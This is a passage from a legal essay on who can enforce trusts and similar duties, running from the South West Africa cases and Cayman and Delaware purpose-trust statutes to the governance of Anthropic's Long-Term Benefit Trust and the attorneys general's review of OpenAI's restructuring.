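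The judges also worried that a mandatory, a state holding a mandate, would have to answer to 40 or 50 governments with different views. Chancellor Marvel had a similar reason for refusing to let the public sue Howard Hughes's medical institute. But he could leave enforcement to Delaware's attorney general, while the League, which had supervised the mandates, had been gone for twenty years.

Ethiopia and Liberia argued that, if they could not sue, nobody could. The majority replied that a court could not invent a right to avoid that result. In its view, the League's founders had knowingly set up a system that could not force a mandatory to obey, and duties that no court could enforce were normal in international affairs. The majority also said that international law did not recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any state to sue to defend the public interest.

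In *Morice*, Grant held that the trust failed for lack of an enforcer, and the bishop had to give up the money. In The Hague, the lack of an enforcer instead left the trustee in possession, and the majority did not decide whether the trust still existed. The territory's inhabitants had the best claim to take it back, but they could not appear before the court, which hears claims only from states.

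### The dissents

Koo, the court's vice-president, relied on the wording of the dispute clause, which covered "any dispute whatever" about "the provisions of the Mandate". He argued that if the drafters had meant only the article on missionaries, they could have named it. He also thought the veto in the Council explained the clause. In his view, the drafters could not have expected every mandatory to be reasonable, so they gave League members a court as a last resort.

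The American judge Philip Jessup went further, calling the judgment "completely unfounded in law" in Jessup (1966), *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup*. He agreed that states had no general right to sue in the public interest, but argued that treaties could create a right to sue for a particular purpose, and often had. In the *Wimbledon* case of the 1920s, for example, Germany had turned a British ship, chartered by a French company, away from the Kiel Canal. Italy and Japan joined Britain and France in suing, and the Permanent Court let them sue without proving they had lost any money. Jessup also asked why a treaty would let states bring a case they had no right to win.

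The dissenters had the better reading of this mandate. The majority's best point is the comparison with the minority treaties, which shows that the drafters could have been clearer. The records of the negotiations give this point some support, since the dispute clause first appeared alongside proposals about trade. Yet on the majority's view, a League member could have sued South Africa for expelling a missionary but not for imposing apartheid on the whole population. The majority said that the drafters had routinely put the same clause into every mandate, including those with many trading rights. That may explain why this mandate has the clause, but it is a weak reason to read "the provisions of the Mandate" as meaning one article.

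### From the judgment to independence

The General Assembly declared the mandate at an end in October 1966. South Africa ignored the declaration, and ignored the Security Council when it took the same position, as Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia* recounts. The Security Council then asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence. A UN body that asks for advice does not have to show a legal right of its own, the requirement that had stopped Ethiopia and Liberia. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the court held by 13 votes to 2 that the presence was illegal and that South Africa had to withdraw immediately.

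South Africa stayed in Namibia for almost nineteen more years. The Security Council could have ordered sanctions, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed them in 1981. In 1988, after a long guerrilla war, South Africa agreed to leave under a settlement that also required Cuban troops to leave neighbouring Angola. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

### What took the place of a court

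Congress restored the Smithson fund about eight years after the money arrived. Namibians waited 44 years for independence from the end of the League, and more than 29 from the day Ethiopia and Liberia sued. In both cases the remedy came through politics rather than from a court. Replacing Smithson's money cost the United States a modest sum, and no powerful group stood to gain from leaving the fund empty. By contrast, South Africa's government wanted to keep the territory, and the territory's black majority had no vote with which to remove that government.

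The losses also fell on different people in the two cases. American taxpayers replaced Smithson's capital, and the public he had wanted to help lost some years of museums and research. In South West Africa, the beneficiaries themselves bore the loss, because independence ended apartheid rule but could not undo the years they had lived under it.

A state attorney general has a public duty to protect charities, a court that can hear the case, and officials who will carry out the court's orders. No international official has all three. The General Assembly and the Security Council can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice if their members choose to, but a permanent member of the Security Council can block any attempt to enforce it. Otherwise, enforcement depends on a state volunteering to sue under a treaty that allows it.

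Some treaties allow a member state to sue over a breach that has not specially injured it. Jessup had cited the Genocide Convention as a treaty that protects a common interest rather than its members' separate interests, and in 2022 the International Court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under it over the treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury. The Marshall Islands claimed that nuclear-armed states were failing in their duty to negotiate disarmament, but in 2016 the court dismissed its case against Britain because it found no legal dispute between the two countries when the suit began. The judges had split eight to eight, and the president again cast the deciding vote.

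## Statutes that let a named enforcer stand in for beneficiaries

Some legislatures allow a settlor to create a trust for a purpose and name an enforcer, a person who can take the trustee to court for neglecting that purpose. The trust is then valid even though it has no beneficiaries. The Cayman Islands, Delaware and many other American states allow this, on terms that differ a good deal. A treaty can similarly allow a state to sue over a breach that has done it no particular harm.

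### The Cayman Islands' STAR law

The Cayman legislature passed the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, known as STAR, in 1997, the same year the islands' Court of Appeal ruled against the trust for "the public good" in *Wahr-Hansen*. STAR is now Part VIII of the general trusts statute. The text below comes from the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020). A 2021 revision has replaced it, but the central provision on standing, which the offshore law firm Ogier quotes, has the same wording. STAR applies only if the settlor declares in writing that it does.

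The objects of a STAR trust "may be persons or purposes or both". The persons may be "of any number", and the purposes need only be lawful and not contrary to public policy. Vague wording rarely invalidates the trust, because the court can rewrite the terms or draw up a plan for running it. The court may declare the trust void for uncertainty only if it cannot work out even the general intent. A £1 billion fund "for the benefit of all humanity", which would fail as a private trust under English law, would therefore have a good chance of being valid in the Cayman Islands.

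Apart from a co-trustee or a later trustee, only people "appointed to be enforcers" can enforce a STAR trust. The settlor can appoint them in the trust deed, and the court can also appoint them. An enforcer can be a beneficiary, a lawyer or a friend, and needs no professional qualification. A trustee commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, by accepting the property without taking steps to make sure the settlor understands who will be able to sue.

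Many STAR trusts have beneficiaries, but those beneficiaries lack most of the usual rights. They cannot sue the trustee or the enforcer, and they have no enforceable right to the property. The enforcer, rather than the beneficiaries, has the right to see the accounts and other trust documents. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' work, this appeals to settlors who want to limit what their families know about their wealth. STAR therefore lets a settlor take enforcement away from people who could otherwise have done it, as well as create trusts that would otherwise have nobody to enforce them.

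An enforcer may have a duty to sue or only a right to do so. Unless the deed shows a different intention, the law presumes that the enforcer is a fiduciary, who must act responsibly to see that the trustee carries out the trust properly. If the trustee misuses the property, the enforcer has the same remedies as an ordinary beneficiary against the trustee or a third party who received it. The enforcer acts "on behalf of the trust" and keeps nothing recovered. The settlor can restrict any of these powers, including access to information, in the terms of the appointment.

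If a trustee or another enforcer applies, the court may replace an enforcer who has a duty to act but is "unable, unwilling or unfit" to do so. If a trust is left with no suitable enforcer, the trustee has thirty days to ask the court to appoint one or to supervise the trust itself. A suitable enforcer is a capable adult who either is a beneficiary or has a duty to enforce the trust and is fit and willing to perform it. A trustee who knowingly fails to apply faces a fine of $10,000.

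### Delaware and the Uniform Trust Code

Delaware law validates a trust for any "declared purpose that is not impossible of attainment" (title 12, section 3556, current text as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). The Delaware General Assembly rewrote the section in August 2025 through *House Bill No. 103*, which applies to both existing and new trusts. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) lists uses that include keeping a car collection, maintaining a cryogenically preserved person and, increasingly, protecting the long-term stewardship of a business. Anthropic chose Delaware for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

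Many states have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, with changes. Under section 409, in the version on the Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* page, a purpose trust "may be enforced by a person appointed in the terms of the trust". If the trust names nobody, the court may appoint someone.

| | Cayman STAR | Delaware § 3556 | Uniform Trust Code § 409 |
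|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask the court to replace an enforcer | A trustee or another enforcer | Anyone with a particular interest in the purpose, unless the deed excludes them | Not specified |
| Time limit | None | None, except 110 years for land held directly | 21 years |
| Property the purpose does not need | No special rule | Stays in the trust until it ends | The court may release it |

Delaware's default rules are more open than the Cayman ones. Someone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer, and the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* also allow the settlor to sue. But the deed can exclude outsiders, and the 2025 text allows it to give the enforcer or another person "exclusive standing to enforce the terms of such trust". The deed can also release the enforcer from fiduciary duties.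 Receiving money from the trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so it gives them no right to demand accounts.

The two American statutes differ on surplus property. Suppose someone leaves $5 million to maintain a vintage car at a cost of $10,000 a year. Both statutes confine the money to its "intended use". But under Pennsylvania's version of section 409, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the court may find that "the value of the trust property exceeds the amount required for the intended use". The car will need about $210,000 over 21 years, before inflation and investment returns, so a judge could release most of the fund, normally to the settlor or the settlor's successors. Delaware has no such exception, so the whole $5 million could stay in trust for the car indefinitely.

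Section 409 allows purpose trusts only within narrow limits, which makes it a poor fit for anyone who wants to control a company for generations. The Oregon State Bar (2025) makes this complaint when discussing "steward-ownership", an arrangement in which the people who run a business do not directly profit from its decisions. Oregon passed a separate law for stewardship trusts in 2019. In Delaware, by contrast, a trust can hold shares or other personal property for ever, and Northern Trust's *Advantages of Delaware Trusts* (2026) explains that the time limit on holding land does not apply if a company owns the land.

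### Can a duty exist without a matching right?

David Hayton, quoted by Brown and Iwobi, summed up the orthodox view: "Just as a car needs an engine, so a trust needs a beneficiary." He thought a named enforcer would also suffice, and Chiok sets out two of his arguments. First, English courts had never ruled on a purpose trust whose deed provided an enforcer, so the old cases did not settle the matter. Second, a 1987 statute requires English courts to recognise many foreign trusts, probably including purpose trusts with enforcers, so Hayton saw no logical reason to refuse them under English law. The second argument is weaker, because courts often recognise foreign arrangements that are unavailable under their own law.

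Paul Matthews, another trusts scholar, objects that an obligation is not a trust unless someone holds a matching right. An enforcer can sue, but the trustee does not owe the enforcer the upkeep of the car or the success of the business. If the trustee owes these to nobody, then even with a named enforcer he has only a power to spend the money on the purpose, which he may choose not to use.

His objection also raises the question of who owns the property. Alexandra Braun, a critic of Scotland's 2024 statute on purpose trusts, warned that such trusts could create "unowned" funds, which the settlor's and trustee's creditors could not reach and which had no beneficiaries for a creditor to pursue. The Cayman legislature evidently saw a related difficulty, that a trustee who took a purpose trust's property might argue it was not theft because the property belonged to no one else. STAR therefore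 treats the property, for the purposes of criminal law, "as belonging to others".

That provision supports both sides. Lawmakers needed a fiction because the usual right-holder was missing, as Matthews would expect, but the fiction was easy to write and lets a court convict a thief. An office-holder can also hold property for a time without anyone having an owner's claim to it. Brown and Iwobi cite Lionel Smith's comparison between a Scottish trust and a dead person's estate, which an executor has to administer before handing it on. Matthews may be right about what English judges mean by a trust, but a legislature can still create enforceable duties and give an official or a private person the right to sue over them.

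In *Fiduciary Governance* (2015), Paul Miller and Andrew Gold argue that lawyers have concentrated too much on fiduciaries who serve particular people, as a guardian serves a child. The trustees of a charity or a purpose trust instead govern property for an abstract purpose, and they owe their loyalty to that purpose. This helps with a puzzle that Brown and Iwobi raise about Scotland, where the enforcer, called a "supervisor", is a fiduciary even when the trust has no beneficiaries to whom he could owe duties.

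An adult beneficiary who understands what the trustee has done can forgive a breach that harmed only him, because the loss is his. On this account, an enforcer has lost nothing and has no right of his own to give up, so a promise to let the trustee off would breach the enforcer's own duty. But the enforcer's loyalty to a purpose does not settle who can sue him if he is disloyal. Lord Simonds's objection in *Leahy*, that a purpose cannot sue, applies to the enforcer's duties as much as to the trustee's.

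### The friend who lets the trustee off

Suppose a settlor puts $20 million into a trust to run a seed bank for rare wheat. The deed names an old friend of hers as the only enforcer and gives nobody else the right to sue. She dies a year later. The seed bank is troublesome to run, so the trustee and the friend agree to close it. The money stays invested, and the trustee goes on collecting a fee of 1%, or $200,000 a year.

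Under STAR, the friend has broken his fiduciary duty. Ogier considers the problem of enforcing that duty "solved", because the trustee, another enforcer or someone authorised by the deed can sue him. Here the trustee is a party to the bargain, and there is no other enforcer or authorised person. The trustee has probably committed an offence by not asking the court for a fit enforcer within thirty days, but the fine is less than three weeks' fees, and a prosecutor would first have to find out about the offence. A STAR trust normally needs a licensed trust company as a trustee, and the risk of losing its business is a stronger deterrent for such a company. If the two men shared out the fund, they could go to prison for theft, but it would be much harder to prosecute them for leaving it invested while the seeds die.

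If the friend is ill, bored or no longer opens his letters, the trustee is just as safe from enforcement as if the friend were corrupt. Anyone who understands STAR trusts well can see this weakness, though the Mondaq article attributes criticism of enforcers' effectiveness to "a limited understanding" of them.

In Delaware the result depends on the deed. Under the default rules, a plant breeder who relied on the seed bank could ask the Court of Chancery to remove the friend, and a new enforcer could then sue the trustee. If the deed gave the friend exclusive standing and barred petitions by outsiders, the breeder would have no obvious way to get the case to court. A Delaware deed cannot excuse a fiduciary's wilful misconduct, but someone still has to bring the misconduct before a judge. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a 2026 amendment that allows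 beneficiaries to fill a vacant office, including the enforcer's, by unanimous consent. The amendment does not help here because the seed bank has no beneficiaries and the office is not vacant.

Section 409 leaves a similar gap, because it lets a court appoint an enforcer only where the trust has named nobody. The settlor's heirs might monitor the trust, since they would normally receive whatever remained after 21 years. But like the heir in *Pettingall*, where the money was for a horse's upkeep, they would have reason to protect the fund but no reason to want it spent on its purpose.

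### Safeguards

Making the enforcer a fiduciary only moves the problem, because someone must then be able to sue the enforcer for breach. Brown and Iwobi, however, think that Scotland has answered Morris's question, "who watches the watchmen?", by imposing fiduciary duties on the enforcer. Adding a second enforcer to watch the first leads to Penner's regress, in which each watcher needs another, but it can still help because a secret bargain is harder to strike and keep when more people have to join it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025) proposed a committee of at least three people as well as enforcers, with the trustee barred from both roles. That would defeat the simple bargain over the seed bank, though a settlor could still fill every seat with friends. The bill also let the committee and the enforcers end the trust by unanimous agreement.

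Chambers' *STAR Trusts* reports that in April 2024 the Cayman Grand Court confirmed that an enforcer may ask it to approve a momentous decision in advance. This safeguard depends on the enforcer asking, and an enforcer with something to hide will not ask. Even when a case reaches court, the judge may hear only one side. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) notes that applications to correct a mistake in a Cayman trust deed do not automatically require anyone to argue against them.

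A settlor's own right to sue, as in Delaware, lasts only for the settlor's lifetime. Chiok cites a warning that a settlor who can direct the enforcer may be keeping control of property he claims to have given away. According to Counsel Stack's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule*, Delaware's procedure for modification by consent allows changes to a trust's purpose, and normally requires a serving enforcer's agreement, or at least written non-objection. A compliant enforcer could thus help a living settlor and the trustee replace the purpose without going to court.

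Giving outsiders standing is a better answer, because two people can no longer settle the matter between themselves. In Scotland, anyone with an interest in the purpose can ask a court to order the trustees to carry it out. Bermuda changed its law in 1998 to let its courts hear anyone with a sufficient interest. Chiok objects that outsiders are unlikely to know that the trust exists. This is a serious weakness, but publishing the deed and accounts would largely fix it. STAR trustees must already record every distribution, though the records stay in the trust company's office.

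Publicity would help less if the purpose were the good of humanity. The plant breeder has a particular interest in wheat seeds, but almost everyone's interest in humanity is the "general public interest" that Delaware's default rule excludes. A trust that broad needs an enforcer who has standing without a personal stake and whom the settlor did not choose.

The Cayman statute already provides a public enforcer for certain "exempted trusts", an older type. The Registrar of Trusts, a public official, can demand accounts and exercise the rights that beneficiaries would otherwise have. The registrar answers to the Cabinet as *parens patriae*, the Crown's old protective role. He might neglect the work, as an understaffed attorney general might, but a trustee could not get rid of him by befriending one private person. The legislature expressly excluded STAR trusts from this arrangement.

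## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set up a Delaware purpose trust in 2023 to help keep the company to its mission. The trustees hold a single share, which pays them nothing but lets them choose most of the company's directors. The trust's purpose refers to humanity, but its lawyers have described the enforcers as Anthropic itself and some of the company's long-standing stockholders.

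### One share and four directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share offering, describes this benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

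PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that AI makes this a serious problem. Customers and workers can bargain with the company, but most people AI might harm have no contract with it. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest and gave it a special class of stock, Class T.

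The trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. One milestone was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

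The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first five, and the trustees now elect their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some to protect customers' secrets or avoid unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as an example.

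The trust's right to a warning does not give it a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the release of a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

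The trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must see that Anthropic responsibly balances the good of humanity with its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects.

### Who can sue the trustees

Delaware's purpose trust statute, section 3556, allows a trust deed to name who may enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's deed lets the company enforce the trust, and also groups of stockholders who have held a minimum percentage of its equity for a minimum period. They do not give the percentage or the period.

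The lawyers described the trust agreement as it stood in 2023. Anthropic kept the text private until 26 October 2026, when it published the agreement as an exhibit to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the parties had changed the list of enforcers by then, the filed text would prevail over the lawyers' account.

Suppose the trustees come to believe that a new model is dangerous but keep re-electing directors who want to release it. Anthropic could sue the trustees for neglecting the trust's purpose, but its board, which wants the release, would normally have to authorise the lawsuit. The large stockholders could sue too, but they expect to make money from the model.

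A member of the public would struggle to bring a claim. The trust's purpose covers people the company's conduct materially affects, so someone injured by an earlier model might ask a judge to appoint a new enforcer under Delaware's default rules. But the deed may rule that out, and a fear that everyone shares is probably too general an interest to give someone standing.

If the trustees replaced the directors to delay a profitable model, the stockholders would have both the right to sue and a strong reason to. They might well lose, because the trustees' purpose includes benefiting humanity and a court would probably respect an honest, informed decision. Even so, the trustees would have more reason to fear a lawsuit for being cautious than for being negligent.

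Like the heir in *Pettingall*, who had no reason to see the horse fed, stockholders have a conflict of interest, but in some cases they are better enforcers than he was. For example, if a rival company bribed a trustee, Anthropic's investors and the public would both want the trustee removed. Some of the company's founders may also care enough about its mission to sue over it, though the deed does not depend on this.

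It is also unclear what a court could order. A trustee who squanders money can be ordered to repay it, but these trustees control only votes. A judge might remove a trustee or set aside a director's election. To do so for neglect of the purpose, the judge would have to decide that the trustees' choice of directors was a bad way to balance profit with the good of humanity. The trust in *Re Astor* failed partly because a court had no basis for such decisions. Delaware's statute makes Anthropic's trust valid anyway, but a judge would still find it easier to ask whether the trustees had considered the matter honestly. A lawyer who represented all of humanity could therefore expect to win only in a clear case, such as corruption or a complete failure to act.

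### The attorney general

Delaware's attorney general can enforce charitable trusts, but this one is almost certainly not charitable. Anthropic's lawyers set it up under the section for non-charitable purposes, and the trustees have to consider investors' profits. Even an American court, with its looser test of charity, would find it hard to call such a trust charitable.

The attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for abuse. That remedy threatens the company's existence and would be a poor way to correct trustees who had chosen weak directors. OpenAI's main business is also a PBC, but a charity controls it, which gives attorneys general a power over it that they do not have over Anthropic.

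Anthropic has since had another opportunity to bring in a public enforcer. It committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation investors then expected, the stake would be worth $75 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic said this would let it move between forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to people AI had harmed economically.

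That flexibility has a drawback. If a charity owned the shares, the attorney general could protect them for the charity's purposes, as he protected Howard Hughes's medical institute. But if Anthropic later wants to use its subsidiary's assets differently, no attorney general will have an obvious charitable claim to them.

Anthropic (2026) promises to publish a Public Benefit Report every year, and the first ends with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting". Readers can use the report to criticise Anthropic, but it gives them no right to sue.

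### Changing the deed without the trustees

The 2023 account describes three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights.

| Who must agree | Trustees' consent needed? | When available |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees and stockholders | Yes | At any time |
| Trustees and directors | Yes | Only until the trustees can elect most of the board |
| A supermajority of stockholders | No | At any time, but the required majority rises |

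The time limit on changes by trustees and directors makes sense. Without it, once the trustees can choose most of the board, they could rewrite the deed with the consent of people they had appointed.

The stockholders' power to act alone is more controversial. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic kept the details secret. The company had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The LessWrong version of the post added that a deed could easily leave the trust powerless even if none of its drafters wanted that, because the trust has to resist people with enormous sums at stake.

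Anthropic had already explained that it wanted a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment, and experiments are rarely right on the first try. The required majority rises over time because mistakes should become rarer with experience while the stakes become higher. The 2026 prospectus similarly referred to preserving "long-term flexibility", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Anthropic declined to comment for the story.

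This is a good reason to allow amendments, but a weaker one for giving stockholders the final say. Anthropic created the trust because stockholders' financial interests might conflict with humanity's, and the failsafe lets stockholders end the trust in such a conflict. Anthropic could instead have required the approval of a court or an independent body. The objection would be much less serious if the failsafe required a very high supermajority, so the secrecy about the percentages badly damaged Anthropic's case.

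The charter also gives the trust some protection. On Stein-Perlman's reading of the 2024 version, changing the article on Class T stock required both a set level of stockholder support and the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that would be six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. A later version, which loops examined in October 2026, gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with its consent. Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the deed, which Anthropic published less than three weeks later.

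The share offering also changed who the stockholders are. Anthropic's seven founders now have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through a special Class F share. If those votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot remove the trust unless the founders agree. The founders could still remove it if enough other stockholders voted with them.

### Suing the directors

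Section 365 of Delaware's public benefit corporation statute requires Anthropic's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. It also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by Anthropic's technology may have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for giving humanity too little weight.

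Under section 367, only stockholders can bring that claim, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so while it was private a claim required a holding of about:

2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). The threshold for suing is now $2 million of stock, about one part in 750,000 of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A campaign group or a wealthy critic could buy that much in order to sue. The listing therefore widened access to the courts more than anything known about the trust deed.

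Such a group would still find it hard to win. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned their shares when the disputed decision was made, so the group would have to buy in advance. Section 365 also protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Directors might fail that test if they never discussed a known danger, but they would probably pass if they read a safety report, debated it and released the model anyway.

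On a plain reading, the trust itself cannot bring this claim, because its one share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market value. It has to rely instead on its power to replace directors.

### Trustees and directors since 2023

The trustees have used that power mainly to fill seats. Their choices include Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. By a process of elimination, they also appear to have chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director.

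Narasimhan joined in April 2026, and Kreps resigned in May. By loops's count, the trust's appointees held four of the seven seats for at most about five weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

The trustees had gone five months without the board majority that Anthropic had created the trust to provide. They may have had good reasons, since finding a director for a company about to go public takes time, and a slow search is not necessarily a breach of duty. But if the delay was a breach, the known enforcers were Anthropic, whose chief executive had gained the casting vote, and stockholders, whose directors had gained influence.

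Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the other trustees at that time as Stubbs, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. One seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined in January and left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

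Anthropic emphasises that trustees are independent of its managers and investors and hold no equity. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar's later job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who can move straight to a senior post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A ban on owning shares does not remove that reason, but a waiting period before taking such a post would.

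### Founders and employees

The prospectus set out a new division of power, in which the trust elects four directors and the founders can in practice elect the other three. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of ordinary stockholders.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a TechCrunch report on a condition attached to one of the trust's four board seats, that of the "designated" director. If the trustees choose someone for this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. The trustees can therefore make these decisions freely for only three of the board's seven seats.

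Stock exchange rules usually require a nominating committee to be independent. But because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal power has thus allowed one of the company's top managers to help decide whether to contest the trust's choice of director.

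*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support that description. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research organisation, while the four in office in October 2026 had made their careers in health, security, economics and physics.

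The employees might support the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many of them presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission, but they also depend on its managers for their jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

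## OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware

No attorney general has an obvious way to enforce Anthropic's trust. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, can both act to protect its purpose. That purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 both attorneys general let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments, and thirteen months later California sued OpenAI.

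The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Humanity therefore has somebody who can ask a court for an order, as Grant required in *Morice*. OpenAI's purpose is also narrower than the "public good" that failed in *Wahr-Hansen*, since it concerns one technology, and neither state treated it as too vague to be charitable. But a judge would still have to decide what benefits humanity before ordering OpenAI to do it.

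### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 deal

From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a company that could take investment but capped investors' profits. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also kept the right to govern AGI if OpenAI built it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation (PBC), the same type of company as Anthropic, would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

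Under that plan the nonprofit would have had only a minority stockholder's vote. The attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they have less power over a business once a charity gives up control of it.

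Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Both had leverage because OpenAI stood to lose half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank if it could not restructure.

Civic groups wanted the attorneys general to go further. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and have its charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits. It cited earlier cases in which his office had protected billions of dollars. Campaigners had previously cited Blue Cross of California as a model.

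On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control of the business, which would still become a PBC without profit caps. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Public criticism and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, may also have contributed, but only the attorneys general were conducting an official review that OpenAI had to get through.

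Ten days later OpenAI answered the petition in a letter to Bonta, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments failed once the facts were corrected (OpenAI 2025). A footnote mentioned other issues, including the extent of Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. The change of plan did not satisfy Public Citizen either. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the new plan, arguing that OpenAI as a whole had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

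In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings warned OpenAI's board to improve safety. According to MLex (2025), they told the board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this. At that point, they treated safety as a matter of charity law. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* notes that the two had "unique powers to regulate nonprofits" such as OpenAI.

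Bonta's office signed a memorandum with the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. OpenAI then completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain compares the result with what came before:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Manages it | None beyond a minority vote | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
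| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

Because both officials agreed not to object, no judge had to decide whether these terms were good enough. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court said that an attorney general who does not challenge a charity's deal effectively ratifies it for the beneficiaries. On that view, by not objecting, Jennings came close to consenting to the deal on humanity's behalf.

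### The price

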